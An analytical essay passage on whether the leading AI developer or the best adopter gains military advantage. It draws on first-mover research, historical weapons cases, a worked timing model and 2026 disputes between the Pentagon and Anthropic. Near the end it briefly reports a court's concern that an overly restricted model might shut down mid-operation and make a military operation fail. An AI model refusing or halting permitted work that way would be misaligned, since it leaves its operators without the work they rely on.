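Business researchers had the opposite problem. Until the 1990s most studies found that the first company in a market gained a large and lasting advantage. Many relied on a database of surviving businesses, in which pioneers held about 30 per cent of their markets on average and almost half were market leaders. The companies themselves reported whether they were pioneers, and 52 per cent said they were.

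In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) used articles and books written at the time, which let them find companies that had since disappeared. Among the 36 kinds of product they examined in detail, 47 per cent of the true pioneers had failed. Pioneers held an average of 10 per cent of the market, counting the failures as zero, and only four of the 36, or 11 per cent, were still leaders. Many companies famous as pioneers were in fact followers. When Xerox entered the copier market in 1959, it had about 30 competitors, including 3M, which had been selling a copier since 1950.

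Their results also suggest that choosing famous cases can exaggerate how often pioneers stay in the lead. In a sample of seven products with well-known pioneers, two of the pioneers were still leaders. In a sample of 17 recent consumer products, chosen without regard to fame, only one pioneer was. The samples are small, but the difference is in the direction we would expect.

Golder and Tellis covered about 500 brands in 50 kinds of product, or roughly ten each, so a brand picked at random would be the leader about 10 per cent of the time. On that rough comparison, pioneers, at 11 per cent, did about as well as anyone else, so the figure is not strong evidence that it is bad to go first. "Early leaders", which entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, had a failure rate of only 8 per cent. But the definition favours them, because a company had to be already leading a growing market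 to count as an early leader. Calling Germany the natural exploiter of the tank because it won in 1940 makes the same mistake of choosing the exploiter by its success.

Decades of further research have not settled the matter. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, Marvin Lieberman thinks researchers still have no good way of counting pioneers that failed. Lieberman, whose 1988 review with David Montgomery started much of the debate, believes that first movers do badly on balance but that going first is better in some circumstances. Another unsolved problem is that pioneers may have been stronger companies to begin with. Two researchers proposed in 2023 that studies should estimate how the same company would have done if it had waited.

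The American cases in the table have the same problem. The United States could afford to develop stealth aircraft, and it could also afford the tankers, satellites and trained crews that made them useful. It might have been the main exploiter of stealth even if another country had built the first stealth aircraft, so the record can't show how much of its advantage came from inventing the technology and how much came from being rich.

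### Winning the campaign and losing the war

The answer also depends on how success is measured. A 1997 study by Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that researchers were far more likely to find an advantage in going first if they measured market share instead of something like profit. For weapons, winning a campaign is a bit like gaining market share and winning the war is closer to making a profit, so counting campaigns may favor inventors more than counting wars.

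Germany and Japan are the most admired exploiters in popular accounts, and both lost their wars. German submarines did enormous damage in the First World War, but they also helped bring the United States into it. In the table, exploiters won the war in only two of the five cases where they had adopted another state's invention, but in five of the six where they had invented the weapon themselves.

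Germany and Japan lost mainly because they fought coalitions with far more people and industry, so their defeats don't show that borrowing weapons makes states lose wars. But a state that judged the value of exploiting a weapon by Germany's defeat of France in 1940 would overestimate it, because that was when the value was highest.

Prussia is the best example of an exploiter that won its wars, but even its advantage did not last. Weapons and Warfare describes the First World War as a collision between the methods Prussia had developed and neighbours who were by then similarly equipped. Germany lost that war after more than four years of fighting.

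## Whether the leading AI developer would gain the military advantage

American companies lead Chinese ones in AI models by some months, and writers disagree about how much military advantage such a lead can bring. Some expect the advantage to go to the military that adopts AI best, wherever the models come from. Others expect it to go to the state with the broadest base of AI industry and engineers. A third group thinks the leading developer could get so far ahead that a rival's better organisation would not make up for the gap.

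### The best adopter

In his 2018 article, Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, because armed forces can build it into almost anything. If the military uses of AI stay close to the commercial ones, he expects companies to spread the technology quickly. The great powers would then have systems of about the same quality, and the advantage would go to whichever military designed its forces, training and plans around them.

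Horowitz thinks Project Maven is easy to adopt because sorting drone video threatens no important career, as his theory of adoption capacity would suggest. Uses of AI that would change which jobs matter are much harder to adopt. The US Navy had an experimental drone, the X-47B, that could take off from and land on a carrier without a pilot. Instead of developing an armed version, the navy paid for a drone that refuels piloted fighters. Horowitz thought people might look back on this decision as an early sign of American decline.

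Horowitz also describes conditions in which the developer would keep its lead. Software that runs a whole battle at machine speed may have no civilian equivalent to copy, and the computing power needed to train advanced models may be too expensive for most countries. Both this scenario and the one in which the technology spreads have partly come true. Good models spread within months, but the chips to train the best ones are expensive and hard for China to get.

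In *The Quick and the Dead*, a report from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Clark, Crone and Patt distinguish two ways military revolutions have happened. In one, a single country has the technology, as the United States did at first with guided weapons and the data networks that direct them. In the other, everybody has the technology but only one military organises itself to use it, as Prussia did with railways. They expect the next revolution to follow the railway pattern, because AI, cloud computing and digital manufacturing are available worldwide.

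In their view, the advantage will go to the force that changes fastest between battles. Units and intelligence agencies collect data on the enemy's actions, engineers use it to alter software, tactics and equipment, and the whole force adopts the changes before the enemy can respond. The main example is Ukraine's naval drones. Small teams kept changing the hulls, weapons and software after each attack, and drove the Russian fleet out of the open Black Sea without relying on any single outstanding weapon.

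*Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It was written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which campaigns for American technological strength. In an opening letter, the group's chairman, former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and its president write that many innovations no longer give a lasting advantage and that whoever learns fastest wins.

Clark and colleagues say the first military to build the right infrastructure could gain an advantage that rivals may never overcome. But Prussia's advantage lasted only a few decades, because its neighbours built railways and general staffs too. A system for learning quickly may be harder to copy than a drone, but Russia has already learned to follow Ukrainian changes fast. The railway comparison fits AI software better than AI chips, because Austria could have bought all the rails it wanted in 1866,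 while the United States restricts the chips that China can buy.

### The broadest industrial base

Ding and Dafoe agree that owning the technology is not enough to gain a military advantage, but they doubt that a good military organisation can make up for a weak civilian industry. Their argument depends on AI being a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, spreads into most activities and requires other changes before it brings large benefits. Factories saved little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came once each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory. Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919, decades after the first industrial dynamos.

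From this they predict that such a technology will affect armed forces in three ways. It will make small improvements to many things, from searchlights to the control of guns, rather than just produce one great weapon. It will raise the output of the factories that supply the military. Most of the effect will come late, because armed forces must first train specialists and reorganise. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because captains did not want to take orders from the shore.

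Ding and Dafoe expect a broad civilian industry to give a military a large advantage, because most of the specialists, suppliers and improvements are civilian. They tested this by comparing Britain with Russia before and during the First World War.

Britain had a strong electrical industry, and its forces became very good at using radio and at intercepting and decoding German messages. Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. Its military tried to make up for this by training scientists, paying for research and buying more electricity than anyone else in the country. It had some successes. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn about them.

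But Russia could not extend these successes to the whole army. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of its two armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians had too few people who could encrypt messages, so the Germans could listen to their marching orders. Germany captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers.

Russia was also poorer than Britain, and its army may have been worse at adopting anything new. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which appeared at about the same time but needed a much smaller group of experts. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best types were as good as foreign ones. It was much closer to Britain in submarines than in electrical equipment, which suggests that general backwardness does not fully explain the electrical gap.

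This is a clever comparison, but the two technologies overlap. Russia depended on Germany for its submarines' engines, so its weak industry held back the submarines too. A navy can also buy 18 good submarines and still train most of its people badly, which would hurt its use of radio far more than its use of submarines. Ding and Dafoe themselves warn against generalising from one case.

For AI, they expect a large supply of ordinary AI engineers to matter more than a few star researchers or the most advanced model. This does not clearly favour China or the United States. China has enormous manufacturing capacity and a policy of spreading AI through the economy, while the United States has far more computing power and the leading software companies.

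Ding and Dafoe also suggest that the largest military effects might not come until the 2050s, if AI takes as long as electricity did. That now looks too late. Factories had to replace their machinery to use electricity properly, but AI runs on computers and networks that armed forces already have. By 2026 the American military was using it to help choose targets in a war. Ding and Dafoe could reply that early uses are not the same as wide adoption, and they mention evidence that newer technologies bring benefits sooner.

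### A lead that compounds

The argument for the developer starts from something that no tank or carrier could do, which is to help design its successor. It goes roughly like this:

1. A company builds a model that can do much of the work of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. It runs many copies at once, so its research speeds up.
3. The next model arrives sooner and is better at research than the last.
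4. A lead of a few months grows into a very large difference in ability.
5. The company's government uses the models to find weaknesses in enemy networks, plan operations and design weapons, and it acts before its rival can catch up.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known version of this. In it, an American company uses its own AI agents to speed up its research. China steals one of its models but remains behind, largely because it has less computing power.

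American officials have made similar claims about the value of a lead. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, quotes CIA director John Ratcliffe calling AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". It also reports that people in the Trump administration answered calls to slow AI development by asking what China would do. They feared losing a lead they estimated at about six months.

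Critics have disputed different steps of the argument. In 2018 Horowitz wrote that being first to human-level general AI would matter only if it locked in economic or military leadership, and he thought one country was unlikely to get far enough ahead to do that before others caught up. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), accept that models may improve quickly but expect people and institutions to adopt them much more slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Their objection applies mainly to the last step, since a company can speed up its own research without waiting for an army to reorganise.

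*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats a decisive lead in AI as a serious possibility and predicts that rivals would therefore sabotage any state that got close to one. If that is right, a decisive lead might itself provoke a war.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb showed that even a complete lead can be hard to use. An AI lead might be more useful in disputes short of war, because a government can break into a rival's networks without killing anyone.

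Hacking is therefore the best place to look for a developer's advantage, but the evidence is mixed. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, was testing whether Mythos could break into very well-defended foreign networks. One official who had recently left the government said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". But the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Anthropic's June version in British tests within about five months.

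### A timing rule

Each military needs time to turn an AI model into a working system, with trained people and a place in its plans. The follower fields a system first if the leader takes longer to do this than the follower, and the difference is greater than the time between the leader's model and the follower's equivalent.

Suppose the gap is eight months, the follower needs 36 months to adopt and the leader needs 60:

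1. The leader has its model at month 0 and fields a system at month 60.
2. The follower has an equivalent model at month 8.
3. It fields a system at month 8 + 36 = 44, which is 16 months before the leader.

In this example, the leader takes 24 months longer than the follower to adopt a model, which is three times its lead in models, so the follower could be much further behind and still field the technology first. The adoption times are invented. Nobody has measured them for the United States and China, and China's may not be shorter.

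The military that fields AI first may also not stay ahead. Once a military has reorganised to use AI, it can quickly replace one model with a better one. A Pentagon official told The New York Times that the department had recently put a version of Google's Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release. In the example, the leader finishes its reorganisation at month 60 and can then install its newest model, which is eight months ahead of anything the follower has. The follower's advantage therefore lasts from month 44 to month 60. The leader could do very badly in a war during those 16 months, as France did in 1940, but might not in a war at month 70.

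The result changes if AI shortens the time adoption takes. Models can write the software that connects old systems, produce training material and run simulated exercises. The table shows how the result in the example changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Follower fields | Leader fields | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | Month 44 | Month 60 | Follower, by 16 months |
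| AI halves both adoption times | Month 26 | Month 30 | Follower, by 4 months |
| AI cuts both to a third | Month 20 | Month 20 | Neither |
| AI cuts both to a quarter | Month 17 | Month 15 | Leader, by 2 months |
| AI halves only the leader's adoption time | Month 44 | Month 30 | Leader, by 14 months |
| The use takes either side 3 months to adopt | Month 11 | Month 3 | Leader, by 8 months |

If AI shortens both sides' adoption times by the same proportion, it helps the leader, because the difference between those times shrinks while the model gap stays the same. The last row resembles hacking, where a small team of experts can start using a better model without reorganising an army. The developer has its best chance in uses like this, and the follower in uses that require the armed forces to change how thousands of people work.

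Clark and colleagues doubt that AI will shorten adoption much by itself. They warn that without better infrastructure it will only speed up thinking "inside the same bottlenecks". They blame the separation between the people who fight and those who buy equipment, the legal division between military operations and intelligence, and budgets that pay for predicted needs instead of present ones. These add weeks for security reviews, months for moving money and years for formal approvals. A model can draft the paperwork in minutes, but an official still has to sign it. If officials accounted for 30 of the leader's 60 months and AI halved only the other 30, the leader would need 45 months, and the follower would still field first at month 44.

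### When the model gap grows

The rule also assumes a constant gap, which is exactly what people who expect the lead to compound deny. Suppose that at month 0 the leader's models start to do research and its progress doubles in speed, while the follower continues at the old speed, eight months behind:

1. By month 16 the leader has made 32 months' worth of progress at the old speed.
2. The follower needs 32 months to cover the same distance, plus the eight it was behind, so it reaches that level at month 40.
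3. The gap for this model is 24 months, equal to the leader's extra adoption time.

With the same adoption times as before, both sides would take until month 76 to field a system that required the month-16 model. The leader would be first to field any system that required a later model.

But the follower might speed up too. At month 8, its models are as good as the leader's were at month 0. If its research also doubles in speed at that point, it stays eight months behind. The difference in ability doubles, because eight months now contain twice as much progress, but the delay does not grow. AI that does research therefore lengthens the delay only if something stops the follower from getting the same acceleration later.

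A shortage of computing power is the most likely obstacle for the leader's rivals. A company that can run a million copies of an AI researcher will probably make faster progress than one that can run 50,000, though perhaps not 20 times faster. American export controls on chips could therefore have a larger effect once AI does most of the research. Secrecy would also help the leader, because rivals cannot train on the answers of a model they have no access to.

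Even a constant delay could be dangerous for the follower if progress became fast enough. Eight months made little difference between two battleships, but could make a great difference between two AI systems if each year brought as much progress as the previous ten. The leader could gain the advantage if it did something decisive during the delay, which would depend on how quickly its armed forces or intelligence agencies could use a new model.

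### American adoption in 2026

In 2026, the US military used Maven, an AI system supplied by Palantir, to analyse intelligence and suggest targets for air strikes in the war with Iran. At the start of that year, the Pentagon relied on one company, Anthropic, for the AI models on its classified networks.

Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that Raytheon does not tell the government how it may use the missiles it buys.

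After the talks failed, Hegseth told the Pentagon on 27 February to bar its contractors and their partners from doing business with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). He set six months for moving to another supplier. The Pentagon formally declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that a memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems.

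Orders to stop using Anthropic's products moved slowly through the Pentagon. *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), from the news site Breaking Defense, traces them through several memos. The Pentagon narrowed the original ban to work on defence contracts. On 2 April it sent an almost identical memo, which restarted the 180-day countdown and moved the deadline from 2 to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own order, of less than a page, until 21 May. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Even finding the products was difficult, because software companies often build on each other's products.

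The Air Force then paused the order. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes what seems to be the same order as a letter that many of the largest contractors received in mid-July. Within a month they got another message telling them to stand by, with nothing to remove for the time being, and warning that the instructions could change again with the court cases. A Pentagon official called the change temporary and said the requirement to remove Anthropic was absolute.

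The courts have also disagreed about the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, which relied on two different laws. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that a federal judge in California struck down the blacklisting under one of them on 27 August. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views on AI safety, and also blocked the order barring contractors from doing any business with it. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026). The majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down and make a military operation fail. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

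Replacing Anthropic's models took the Pentagon less time than the paperwork. In March its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that the move was about 90 per cent complete for classified work. Maven had switched months earlier. Officials had told The New York Times in August that the figure was close to 100 per cent, so these numbers are probably rough.

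Michael said that depending on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company made it, because the leader in AI changes every month or so. The Pentagon now uses several models. Michael also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, but he was not a neutral judge because he was speaking in the middle of a lawsuit.

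Replacing a supplier on secret networks in about seven months during a war is quick for a defence ministry. But this was mostly the easy part of adoption, since users kept their jobs and methods and only the model changed. We can infer little from it about how long the US military would need to reorganise itself around AI.

There are signs that this will be much slower. One official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes at home, with his own subscription to Claude, what took him four hours on government computers. This is one anonymous person's estimate of his own office work, but a twelvefold difference is large. The Pentagon's general AI service, GenAI.mil, did not let him build agents or connect the AI to his email. A different official had told staff not to bring him any work they had not run through AI at least once. Staff will use AI because of that rule, but they will not learn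 from it what they should do differently.

The dispute also showed that a country can lead in AI without its military having full use of the best models. The Pentagon had just banned Anthropic when the company announced Mythos. "Panic set in," a former official told The New York Times. The NSA got permission to use Mythos experimentally, but the Pentagon did not allow other users to analyse intelligence or write code with Claude.

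### How AI differs from tanks and carriers

The inventors in the historical cases are states, but in AI they are companies that decide for themselves what to build and whom to sell to. Private companies also developed some earlier military technologies. Vickers sold tanks to the Soviet Union after the British army lost interest, and Rolls-Royce sold it jet engines. But governments were the main customers for those products, while AI companies have a huge civilian market and can afford to refuse a military contract. The US military is therefore a follower of American industry, only a few days behind when the company and the Pentagon agree, though it can be much further behind when they don't.

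A Chinese company would probably find it harder to refuse the PLA in public than an American company would to refuse the American military, which may give China faster access to its own best models. But the American government has other ways to influence its companies. In June 2026 it cut off access to Mythos for foreigners, including some of the engineers who had developed it, and lifted the ban two weeks later. In August it told the leading developers that it would review new models before release, though it exempted open models, including many Chinese ones.

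A stolen AI model works as well as the original, but running it for a large military takes many advanced chips. American experts quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer think China is at most about six months behind in the best models but probably years behind in making the chips. Stalin was in a similar position when he had a plan of the atomic bomb but no plutonium. The comparison is weaker for drones, which need only small models, so China may be nearly equal to the United States in some military uses of AI and far behind in others.

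Companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so estimates of the gap based on released models can be too small. If the American military got a model six months before its public release, and China matched it eight months after the release, the gap in the timing rule would be 14 months instead of eight. The follower in the original example would still field first, at month 50. Navies sometimes held back new weapons, but an AI company may hold back a model for safety or commercial reasons without giving its government early access. A model that nobody outside the company has used is also less useful to a military, because users keep discovering what new models can do after release.

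The number of competitors also matters. Horowitz expected competition in AI to resemble that in steel and chemicals before 1914, with companies in Germany, Japan, Brazil or Singapore among the possible leaders. So far, the United States and China have been the main competitors for the best models. Followers succeeded in the past in large part because there were many of them, so their record gives little reason to expect the only serious follower in AI to succeed.

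Finally, a carrier stayed much the same ship for twenty years, while some AI models change every few weeks. This makes it hard to tell when a follower has fielded an equivalent, because the leader may have adopted a newer model before anyone finishes testing. It also reduces the disadvantage of starting early. Britain had to keep using its first carriers for decades, but the Pentagon replaced the model in Maven within months. Early investments can still be a burden if a military builds its training and command system, which take much longer to change than the software, around what the first models could do.
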